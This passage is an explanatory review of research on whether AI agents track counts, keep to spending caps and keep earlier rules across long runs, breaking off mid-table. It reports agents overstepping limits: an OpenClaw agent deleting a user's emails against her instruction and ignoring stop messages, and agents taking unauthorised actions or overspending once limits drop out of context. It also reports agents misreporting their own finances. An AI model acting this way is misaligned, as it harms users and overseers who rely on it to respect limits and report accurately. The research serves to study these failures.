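Identical items are hard to count in writing because a written note can't be tied to a place in the string. If a model writes "30 so far", nothing distinguishes the thirtieth "a" from the thirty-first. Entries in a purchase log can be told apart. After the entry "12 March, Bolt Supplies, order 1187, $40", the model can write "total after order 1187: $312" and later find the next order. The signpost tokens that Kraus and colleagues added to their training data also mark places that a note can refer to.

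Dai and Fan tested this explanation with three tasks in which every step has something distinctive to refer to. The model had to follow a chain of words that each pointed to the next, apply a list of additions and subtractions to a starting value, or follow the transitions of a four-state machine. The longest inputs had 320 steps.

| Model | Identical items | Chain of words | Running total | Four-state machine |
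|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 299 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 115 | at least 320 | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | at least 320 | 276 | at least 320 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra counted about three times as far or more when they could refer to each step. Gemini 3.7 Flash was already good at counting, so its results are less useful for testing the explanation. A separate test, in which models tracked objects through a series of swaps, supports the explanation more broadly. Reasoning improved 12 of the 13 models tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity barely changed.

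These results are encouraging for the spending cap, but they do not come close to establishing an error rate of 1 in 100,000. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 95% of the running-total problems correctly. If the scan covered every length from 1 to 320, that is about 16 wrong answers in 51,360 additions, or roughly one error per 3,200 additions. Claude Sonnet 5's score rounds to 100%, but even 51,360 additions without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 17,000, at 95% confidence. Showing directly, at the same confidence, that at least 99% of 1,000-step runs have no errors would take 299 error-free runs, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%.

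The firm can make its log easier to track by including a customer and a date on each line, which gives the assistant something to refer to. Sixty lines that all read "Reminder sent" are close to the worst case. If the software that writes the log also numbers each customer's reminders, the assistant only has to read the latest number.

Copying a log can corrupt it too. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a string of identical items into a tool call, both failed beyond roughly 420 to 450 items. Gemini 3.7 Flash left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced up to 475 extra copies. A tool that accepts a reference to the stored log avoids this because the model doesn't have to reproduce the contents.

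An assistant also has to keep its total while it writes emails and looks up customers, and there is little evidence on whether such work interferes with counting. Dai and Fan gave two models a second task to do while counting. Following a chain of words cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual value. Applying a rule to a grid cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity to 81%, but a control of the same length cut it to 91%, and there were too few scans to tell the two effects apart. Another task seemed to reduce both models' capacities in single scans, but the effect disappeared when the researchers ran five scans.

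Counting capacity correlates with the length of software tasks a model can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, even after adjusting for general capability. This result comes from 24 models and a search through 66 benchmarks. Adding counting capacity to a forecast of METR's measure improved the forecast on average, but the uncertainty range included zero improvement.

### Counts that don't reach the answer

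A model can give a wrong count while its activations contain the right one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, always answered 8. Yet probes could recover the number of repetitions almost perfectly from every layer after the input embedding.

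Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to a feed-forward block near the end of the network, which made 8 the leading candidate. Switching the block off changed the answer, so the block helps cause the error. But the leading candidate before that block was 12, so the model was not going to output the correct count of 10 even though a probe could find it. Separating the items with commas instead of spaces fixed the count in two of the three models that got it wrong.

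Larger models show a similar gap. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true length in 85% to 96% of cases. Qwen 2.5 models often replaced an odd length with a nearby even number, while Llama 3.1 tended to undercount.

A repair for one model was less effective in another that made the same kind of error. Reversing and halving the output of a late block corrected 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5 32B but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In Qwen, the change fixed 84 wrong answers but broke 182 correct ones.

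Both studies used short lists. Dai and Fan examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that the internal count itself deteriorates on longer sequences. Past a model's counting capacity, no layer gave the exact number. The estimate that a probe read from an early layer still rose with the true count, but more slowly, and the estimate from the last layer fell.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether these activations affect the answer. They replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length, then let the model count further items. In 10 of 13 test cases, gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other string's count. The same test worked in 9 of 20 cases for a second model and 7 of 18 for a third. At least in these models, the activations carry a count that later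 steps build on.

So when the office assistant states a wrong total, it may still have tracked the right one internally. But the firm can't use this hidden count to enforce a limit unless it can read the model's activations and has a probe that stays accurate on long logs.

### 196 tool calls in a row

An agent's records usually arrive over many tool calls rather than in a single prompt. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests this setting with MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers and updates them in 64 rounds. Software tools did the arithmetic, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to call them in the right order and pass the right numbers from one call to the next. A complete run takes 196 calls, with two to set up, three for each round and two to finish.

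In each round, a new result $b'$ replaces one of the four numbers and the others change places:

$$(a, b, c, d) \rightarrow (d, b', b, c).$$

Getting this rearrangement wrong was the most common error. A single wrong number makes the digest wrong, and the model can't guess the answer because similar inputs have completely different digests. But after four rounds, the four numbers are the four most recent results, so the model needs little from far back in the transcript except the words of the original message and the starting values. The task is therefore more like updating a written total after each payment than adding up a morning's receipts from scratch.

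The success rate depends heavily on which runs are included:

| Runs included | Correct digests | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a digest | 21 of 34 (62%) | Accuracy when the model reached an answer |
| All logged sessions with this provider | 21 of 105 (20%) | How often a session produced the right answer |
| Runs that produced a digest, second provider | 0 of 2 | Too few to estimate accuracy |
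| All logged sessions, second provider | 0 of 73 | How rarely this set-up worked at all |

The 62% figure excludes 71 of the 105 sessions because the model produced no digest in them, in many cases because it went into a loop or stopped early. Counting these as failures, as someone waiting for a result would, lowers the figure to 20%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 71 include development runs that the researchers aborted. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional, and the 105 sessions pool several versions of the provider's service.

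If errors were independent, a 62% success rate over 196 calls would mean about one error in 400 calls, and a 20% success rate would mean about one in 120. The model did much better than the 14% success rate that 99% accuracy per call would predict, but it was still far from accurate enough for a dependable 1,000-step run.

But the errors weren't independent. In seven long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps with random slips, but much less with an error that a model tends to make in the same place.

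Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context between calls. Putting the same text in the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, and the model usually looped or finished too soon within the first 12 to 24 calls. The recent numbers also appear in the tool results, so missing data can't fully explain the failures. The model apparently depends on finding its reasoning where it normally appears.

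A firm may not know whether its provider keeps this reasoning. Some services pass it back to the model and others reject it, so the same model can behave differently depending on who runs it. The Qwen3 models in the running-sum test, however, did well even though their earlier reasoning was removed. The difference may be that a user prompted every step in that test, while the MD5 model had to keep the procedure going by itself, but the two experiments also used different models.

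### Does longer reasoning make tracking worse?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that it does beyond about 19 to 31 steps, the point at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. On puzzles about rearranging items, they report 78% accuracy when the shortest solution has 10 steps and 34% when it has 30. They propose that the error rate rises with each step $d$:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

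where $\epsilon_0$ is the initial error rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast it grows, and $L$ is the number of steps over which attention stays reliable. For GPT-4o, they use $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.15$ and $L = 150$, which gives a horizon of 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 0.02, it would be 34.

A rising error rate fits the decline that Sinha and colleagues measured in models that answered without reasoning. But longer reasoning may not cause the errors, because puzzles with longer solutions are also harder. The model has to find a sequence of moves, not just follow one. When Guo and colleagues told the models to take as many steps as they needed on the same problems, accuracy rose by a negligible 0.7 to 1 percentage point, although their argument suggests it should have fallen.

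The paper's evidence for a limit built into transformers is also weak. It derives an upper bound on how many states a transformer can track, but for GPT-4o that bound is about $2^{11{,}275}$, far above the $2^{2{,}212}$ required by its example of a 50-step puzzle. The 22-step horizon comes from the error-rate formula, not from that bound. In the paper's one training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 3.2 points after training on 5,000 correct solutions. The paper acknowledges that this test is too narrow to separate a fixed limit from a lack of training data.

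Models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 were also well behind the frontier by late 2026. In Lee's room-swap test, three newer models got every final position right after 1,000 swaps by reasoning in writing. That result is inconsistent with a general ceiling of 31 steps, though models may still do worse when they have to search for the steps themselves.

Guo and colleagues make a better case for using tools. With access to a program that solves the puzzles exactly, the main models they tested reached 86% to 94% accuracy, compared with 24% to 42% from reasoning alone. GPT-4o's cost per correct answer fell from 8.9 cents to 2.1 cents. The program did the planning as well as the tracking, so a ledger would add less than these figures suggest for an assistant that already knows which payments it made.

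## Do agents stay within a stated budget?

An agent that knows its total still has to compare it with the limit and stop in time. Several recent studies test this by showing the agent how much of its budget is left. Even then, small models without special training often exceed the budget. Training makes them stop in time more often, but not always.

### Tracking a budget and forecasting it

Lin and colleagues distinguish internal budgets, which a model uses up by producing tokens, from external budgets, such as money, time or stock, which its actions use up. An agent usually knows the price of an order before placing it, so it can compare the price with what is left. But it can't know exactly how many tokens its next piece of reasoning will take until the reasoning is written, and keeping a written tally uses tokens too. Software can supply the count, as Anthropic's API does for two of its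 models.

Staying within a budget is also a different task from predicting whether the budget will be enough. Let $C_k$ be the spending up to step $k$, $c_{k+1}$ the price of the next action, and $R_k$ everything the agent will still spend before the task is finished. To respect a cap $B$, the agent has to check before each action that

$$C_k + c_{k+1} \le B.$$

To finish the task within the cap, it needs

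$$C_k + R_k \le B.$$

Tracking provides $C_k$, which is already fixed, while forecasting provides $R_k$, which depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the office assistant has spent $300 of its $500 and is buying parts for a repair. If it knows the $300 figure, it can refuse a $250 order. But it needs a forecast to see that the remaining parts will cost $260 in total, so it will run out of money before the repair is finished. An agent may therefore stay within its cap despite poor forecasts, or lose count despite good ones.

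### Predicting what a task will cost

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BAGEN, tests how well agents forecast the resources they still need to finish a task. Its four environments are the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches, real software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. The agent first does the task without a budget constraint while software records the resources each turn uses. The researchers then replay the run, and at every turn except the last, the same model either forecasts the remaining resource use as a range or declares the task impossible. Because the run is already over, the researchers can check each response against what happened.

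The model receives $C_k$ and has to estimate $R_k$, and it never faces the choice between stopping and overspending.

A forecast range scores zero if it misses the actual remaining usage. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus the width of the range divided by the actual remaining usage, with a minimum of zero. When a task needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while a forecast of 400 to 1,400 scores zero because it is too wide.

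Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In every environment, all five underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and models that were weaker at a task tended to be more optimistic about it. On runs that failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

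Models that were better at a task were not much better at predicting its cost. On the search questions, Opus completed the most tasks (76%), but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation quality, though they are inconsistent about which estimation score this describes.

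Simple arithmetic often predicted spending about as well as the models did. It assumes that the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far, so if the first 3 of 12 turns cost $30,000, it predicts another $90,000 for the remaining 9. In the warehouse, the models usually predicted storage use better than this method did, but the results for total cost were mixed.

Late warnings are still useful. Having the harness stop a run as soon as the model labels the task impossible saves 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowers success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Most of the savings come from the warehouse and software-bug tasks.

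Training improved some forecasts more than others. After supervised training, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether it could still solve a Sokoban puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for resource use contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The same kind of training reached 57% on the search questions and 79% on warehouse costs, so the 47% that the paper's abstract presents as a ceiling applies only to Sokoban. A model can also easily raise this percentage by giving wider ranges. One trained to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide captured the true value over 90% of the time, but its central estimates were typically off by 170%. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of the trained score when tested on another.

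### Displaying the remaining calls

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an agent can see its budget while it works. Their budget tracker adds a short block after every tool result showing how many calls the agent has used and how many are left. The harness stops the run when a budget runs out, so no agent in this study could overspend, but the tracker could change how well the agent used its calls.

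| Task and model | Limit on calls | Success without tracker | Success with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
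| Software bugs, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

The tracker helped most when agents fixed software bugs with a limit of 50 calls. Agents used about 46 calls on average with or without it, but presumably more of the agents with the tracker had a working fix ready before the harness stopped them.

In web research, agents without the tracker tended to stop searching early. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether it was allowed 30 or 100. With a limit of 10, adding the tracker raised the model's searches from 7.9 to 8.5 and its page visits from 0.6 to 1.1. This extra activity is good for research but could be a problem for a firm that wants to limit spending. The tracker's message includes the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources", and an assistant that reads this beside a balance of $400 might look for things to buy.

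The study can't isolate the effect of the count, because the web-research tracker came with detailed advice. For example, the prompt recommended three to five varied queries at a time when at least 70% of the budget was left, and a single focused query when less than 30% was left. Liu and colleagues also don't describe a test in which the agent knows its limit but has to count its own calls. They say that models often underestimate how much they have used, which is a reason to doubt that such an agent would do well.

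The model doesn't have to respond to the budget at all if the software around it decides how to spend. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, let a search program keep the count and choose which line of inquiry to continue. A model scores each line, and the program picks line $i$ with probability proportional to

$$V_i^{1/r},$$

where $V_i$ is its score and $r$ is the fraction of the budget left, taking whichever of tokens and tool calls is scarcer. With two lines scored 0.8 and 0.4, the program picks the better one two times in three at the start. When a quarter of the budget is left, the exponent is 4 and it picks the better one about 94% of the time. The model only has to judge how promising each line is.

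### Training agents to stop in time

If nothing cuts an agent off at its budget, researchers can see whether it stops by itself. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Each budget was a number of steps, calls to the apps or tokens, and the researchers trained a separate model for each type. The prompt gave the total budget, and software added the remaining amount after every turn. An agent that went over could continue, and the software showed it how far over it was.

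Before budget training, the 9-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs across all budgets tested. Given 36 steps, it completed 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. The latest message always gave the remaining amount, so losing count can't explain the overruns. The models may have planned badly, or they may have understood the limit and carried on anyway. Declaring the task complete also takes a step, so an agent that uses its last step on useful work can't finish within budget.

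Lamb and colleagues then compared eleven training objectives. In each case, the model attempted the same task with the same budget eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the group's average. One objective rewarded task success alone, and the other ten also took the budget into account. Five of the eleven show the main differences:

| Objective | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget | Average gap to the best method |
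|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not ranked |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 points |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | falls from 1 towards 0 | falls from 0 towards −1 | 3.8 points |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 0 | 2.9 points |

The last column shows how many fewer tasks each method completed within budget, on average, than the best of the ten methods at each budget. Sigmoid-Gate lowers the score gradually as the agent goes further over budget. Dual applies one penalty that grows with the overspend and another that is the same however large the overspend is. During training, it raises the second penalty, up to a maximum, for any budget that the model exceeds in more than 5% of attempts, and lowers it otherwise.

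The stronger objectives improved both success within budget and compliance, the share of runs that end within budget whether or not the task succeeds. Lamb and colleagues plot compliance instead of listing exact rates. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, but no objective produced full compliance in every setting. Training on task success alone left compliance weak, even though the model saw the same budget messages.

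The improvement carried over to budgets the models hadn't seen in training, to harder AppWorld tasks, and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. The 9-billion-parameter models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The prompt recommended batching calls this way, but the model trained on task success alone made only about one call per step.

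The exact ranking of the methods is less certain. Most comparisons use a single training run, and when the researchers repeated one method with different random seeds, its results differed by about ten points at some budgets.

### Finishing the job or respecting the limit

An agent can comply every time by stopping immediately, but it then completes nothing. A more realistic conflict arises near the end of the budget. Suppose an agent can either give up or make a final attempt that succeeds within budget with probability $p$ and otherwise overspends. Giving up scores 0 under both Gate and Gate-Neg. The final attempt has an expected score of $p$ under Gate, so the agent should always try. Under Gate-Neg, the expected score is

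$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so it should try only if its chance is better than even. At $p = 0.3$, an agent trained with Gate completes 30% of such tasks and overspends on the other 70%. An agent trained with Gate-Neg completes none and never overspends. That matches the pattern Lamb and colleagues found, in which Gate-Neg gave up some successes to avoid violations.

For a token budget, a firm might reasonably prefer Gate and let the harness stop runs that exceed it. For purchases, overspending may cost far more than an unfinished task, which favours a stronger penalty.

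Neither penalty turns the budget into a hard cap. Dual tolerates a 5% overspending rate. An assistant that overspent on 5% of days, independently from day to day, would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 working days without a breach. Dual doesn't guarantee even the 5% rate, because its penalty for overspending has a maximum. The rate is also an average over tasks, so an agent could comply on nearly all the easy ones and overspend regularly on the hard ones. The rate also doesn't measure the size of a breach, so an assistant that exceeds its cap only once a year could still exceed it by $5,000.

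Enforcing the limit during training doesn't necessarily teach an agent to respect it either. One of the eleven objectives stopped every training run at the budget, so the model never exceeded it in training. Lamb and colleagues warn that this isn't evidence that the model would stop without the cutoff. This objective also did worse than Gate at completing tasks within budget, by an average of 7.6 points. Gate let over-budget runs continue but scored them zero, which allowed the model to learn from what it did after exceeding the budget. They conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff in deployment.

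These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may follow a displayed budget more reliably without special training. But a model of the same size without that training would probably do no better if it also had to calculate the remaining budget itself.

### Running a business for months

Simulated businesses come closer to the office assistant's situation, since the agent has to manage money through hundreds of decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. Each agent's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but the agent could keep notes outside the context and check its bank balance with a tool. Software kept the ledger, but the agent had to keep track of its orders and plans.

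The models date from early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed. In those runs, the agent usually assumed an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early, and then tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

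Some agents also got their finances wrong when a single tool call would have returned the correct figure. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the bankruptcy rule. The run was to end if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but the model took this to mean ten days without sales. It wrote that the business had closed, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as theft.

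Notes didn't reliably help. Claude wrote long daily summaries of sales and stock but never looked them up, though writing them may have helped it reason. A full context doesn't explain the failures either. Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token context filled up, and across nine models the date the context filled up had almost no correlation with the date sales stopped.

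Current models still struggle to run a profitable business even when software does the bookkeeping. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each morning, it received a report of its cash, net assets, recent profits and stock. Four of the five models tested, a group that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, earned less than a fixed set of stocking rules. The agents had trouble choosing feasible actions, managing the stock they had committed to and learning from results. These are mostly planning failures, so they don't show that the agents would lose track of their cash.

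A displayed balance can also be out of date. In this simulation, restocking a machine costs 35 yuan per visit, but the software deducts the cost only when the agent closes the day. An agent that has arranged visits to all 20 machines has committed 700 yuan that the morning's balance doesn't reflect. The office assistant faces the same problem when a supplier confirms an order today and charges for it tomorrow. It has to subtract orders that haven't been charged yet, as well as cleared payments, to stay within its cap.

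Shi and colleagues list several related benchmarks, including a version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and others built around supermarkets and online shops. These mainly measure how much the business earns, which is a poor proxy for budget-keeping because an agent can earn little without ever overspending, or spend recklessly and still profit by luck.

In all these experiments, software either reported the agent's spending or provided it on request, so they offer little direct evidence on how often an agent would exceed a cap it had to track unaided. The running-sum tests measure unaided tracking, but they involve no purchases and no limit. A direct test would state the cap once, return a receipt for each purchase but never a balance, and allow the agent to overspend. Repeating the test with the balance displayed would show how many breaches came from losing count.

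## Do agents still obey rules and promises made many steps earlier?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on a computer in her home, to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to its own later message in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

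Yue blamed compaction, writing that her real inbox was large enough to trigger it and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This is her own diagnosis, and in follow-up posts that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

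Compaction doesn't easily explain why the agent didn't stop when Yue told it to. She sent those messages after the deletions had begun, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them, though the harness may not have passed them to the model in time. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." That is weak evidence that the instruction had survived compaction, because her question repeated it.

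An agent can break an old rule because the rule is no longer in its context, or because the rule is there and the model doesn't use it. Splitting self-enforcement into knowing the state, applying the limit and complying assumes that the agent still has the limit, which compaction may have removed.

### When compaction deletes the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each session starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then works through harmless tasks until its history is long enough to compact, and finally receives a request that would break the rule. The request contains all the information needed to carry it out, so if the agent refuses, the rule is probably the reason. Software grades the agent's tool call, for instance by checking the recipient's address.

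Seven models did nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions, or 189 per condition. Four of the conditions show the effect of compaction:

| Condition | Sessions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The agent never receives the rule | 47% |
| The rule is in the full history | 0% |
| The harness compacts the history | 30% |
| The harness compacts the history, then re-inserts the rule | 0% |

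A single compaction therefore undid much of the rule's effect. To find out why, Chen had a language model judge whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Across five models, the rule survived in 90 contexts and was missing from 315, including some from sessions with planted text meant to influence the summary. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 contexts that kept it and in 38% of the 315 that lost it, a rate not far below that of agents that never had a rule.

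An experiment with one model, GLM-5.1, suggests that leaving a rule out of an agent's summary causes the agent to break it. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule and in none when the same summary included it. It also kept the rule throughout a long, uncompacted history, so length alone didn't cause the violations.

In the main test, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of sessions. Chen then let one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pairing:

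| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mostly from its summaries, since it broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. The table only partly supports this, because violations after a DeepSeek summary ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was the agent.

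The 30% figure also depends on how short the summaries are, and Chen deliberately kept them short. With a 300-word budget, the rule survived in 88% of summaries and agents broke it in 7% of sessions. With a 15-word budget, it survived in 23% and agents broke it in 28%. Longer summaries should therefore lose fewer rules, but in a long run a rule has to survive every compaction. In one test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

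Existing software for building agents didn't do better. With the standard summariser in LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen framework keeps only the most recent messages, so it always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek broke it in every run. A method that kept the oldest message as well as the newest preserved the rule and produced no violations.

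Compaction mainly increased violations of rules that a model has no other reason to follow. Violations of five arbitrary company policies rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to refuse such disclosures even without a rule, but they don't tend to refuse purchases above $100, and violations of that limit rose by 43 points. The office assistant's reminder limit and spending cap are also arbitrary company policies.

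The increase in violations also depended on where the operator put the rule. Three models showed no increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the context, because the harness didn't compact that message. The increase was 50 points for a rule in a user's message, 45 for one in a memory entry and 33 for one in a tool result. An operator who can't use the system message can have the harness store the rule separately and re-insert it after each compaction. Re-inserting it took about 47 tokens and didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

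However, each of Chen's nine rules can be checked from the proposed action alone. A rule such as "at most three reminders per customer" also requires a count of the reminders already sent. If the summary dropped both the rule and the count, re-inserting the rule restores only the limit.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found a similar contrast in 1,800 simulated runs, in which five models handled work such as email, refunds and cloud operations. The researchers removed the limits from the summary themselves, so the results don't measure how often compaction deletes them. In ten of the settings, with pressure to finish the job, agents without their limits took an unauthorised action in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, agents took no unauthorised actions in any of the 250 runs.

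Ying and colleagues tested compaction separately in four of these settings. Agents took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them. In one setting, which resembles Yue's case, the agent was supposed to prepare to undo a faulty software release and wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the need for approval, and the agent went ahead in all 25 runs. Ying and colleagues suggest that prohibitions are easy to lose because a summary can describe what the agent has done and what remains without mentioning them.

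Agents sometimes broke their limits even when they could see them. In an earlier experiment with six other settings, this happened in 28 of the 300 runs where the limits were visible and the agent had a tool that could break them.

### When the rule is in the context but the agent doesn't use it

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure without any compaction. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data before deleting it. They then have a long, harmless conversation about subjects such as Kyoto and architecture, after which the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. The backup rule still applies and is still in the context, but in some versions the user doesn't repeat it.

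The researchers varied both the length of the conversation and whether the user repeated the rule. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely, for example by deleting the file without a backup:

| History | Rule repeated in the last request | Rule only in the first request |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Violations increased only when the history was long and the reminder was missing. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, so an agent can start to overlook rules long before it fills a modern context window.

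Shen and colleagues also compare matched runs of the same scenario. They call a pair GHOST when the model finishes the task safely if the user repeats the rule but unsafely if the user doesn't. For GPT-5.5, 11.5% of pairs were GHOST. Across seven models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

These results don't show whether the model forgot the rule or misapplied it. After dozens of messages about other things, it might read "delete the file" as a new order that replaces the old condition. The wording can't be the only cause, since the same request rarely led to violations after a short history, but a longer gap may make the model more likely to read it that way.

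Repeating the specific rule helps much more than a general reminder. A general reminder in the prompt, which left Qwen3.5-4B to find the rule itself, lowered its rate of unsafe completions from 31.1% to 28.0%. A system that stored each rule when the user stated it and repeated the relevant one alongside the new request lowered the rate to 4.3%.

### How a small risk adds up

A low violation rate can still make a violation likely over a long run. Shen and colleagues prove a simple lower bound for this. Call each moment at which the agent could break the rule an opportunity, such as each time it is about to delete a file. Suppose that as long as the agent has kept the rule so far, its risk of breaking it at the next opportunity is at least $e$, whatever else has happened. Then

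$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation in } n \text{ opportunities}) \ge 1-(1-e)^n.$$

Each opportunity to break a rule multiplies the chance of a clean record by at most $1-e$, much as each update does for a running total, but here the opportunities don't have to be independent. If the office assistant has at least a 1% risk of acting without authorisation each time it deletes something, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 deletions is at least $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

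The minimum risk can change over time. If it is $e_k$ at opportunity $k$ and the $e_k$ sum to infinity, the agent will eventually break the rule with probability 1.

The argument fails if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risks are independent and equal to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each is above zero, but they add up to only 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. Repeating the rule or resetting the context could lower the risk. Removing the agent's permission to delete would bring it to zero, as would an external check that reliably refuses every forbidden deletion. In the bound, $n$ counts opportunities to break the rule, so reading a thousand emails doesn't increase it if the agent has no reason to delete any of them.

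GPT-5.5's 12.4% can't directly replace $e$, because it is an average over 103 scenarios. A model that always failed in some scenarios and never in others could have the same average, and an assistant using that model would have no risk if it encountered only scenarios where the model never failed. To use the bound, a firm would need evidence that its agent's risk stays above some minimum, and Shen and colleagues don't establish such a minimum for any agent.

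### Do prohibitions fade faster than duties?

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep following requirements. The experiment simulates the investigation of a software failure. On the second turn, the agent reads a policy with eight formatting rules, made up of three requirements and five prohibitions. Between the 5th and 25th turns, it has to write a long report, which software checks against each rule.

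Mistral Large 3 shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the percentage of its reports that followed each rule, with 30 reports per turn:

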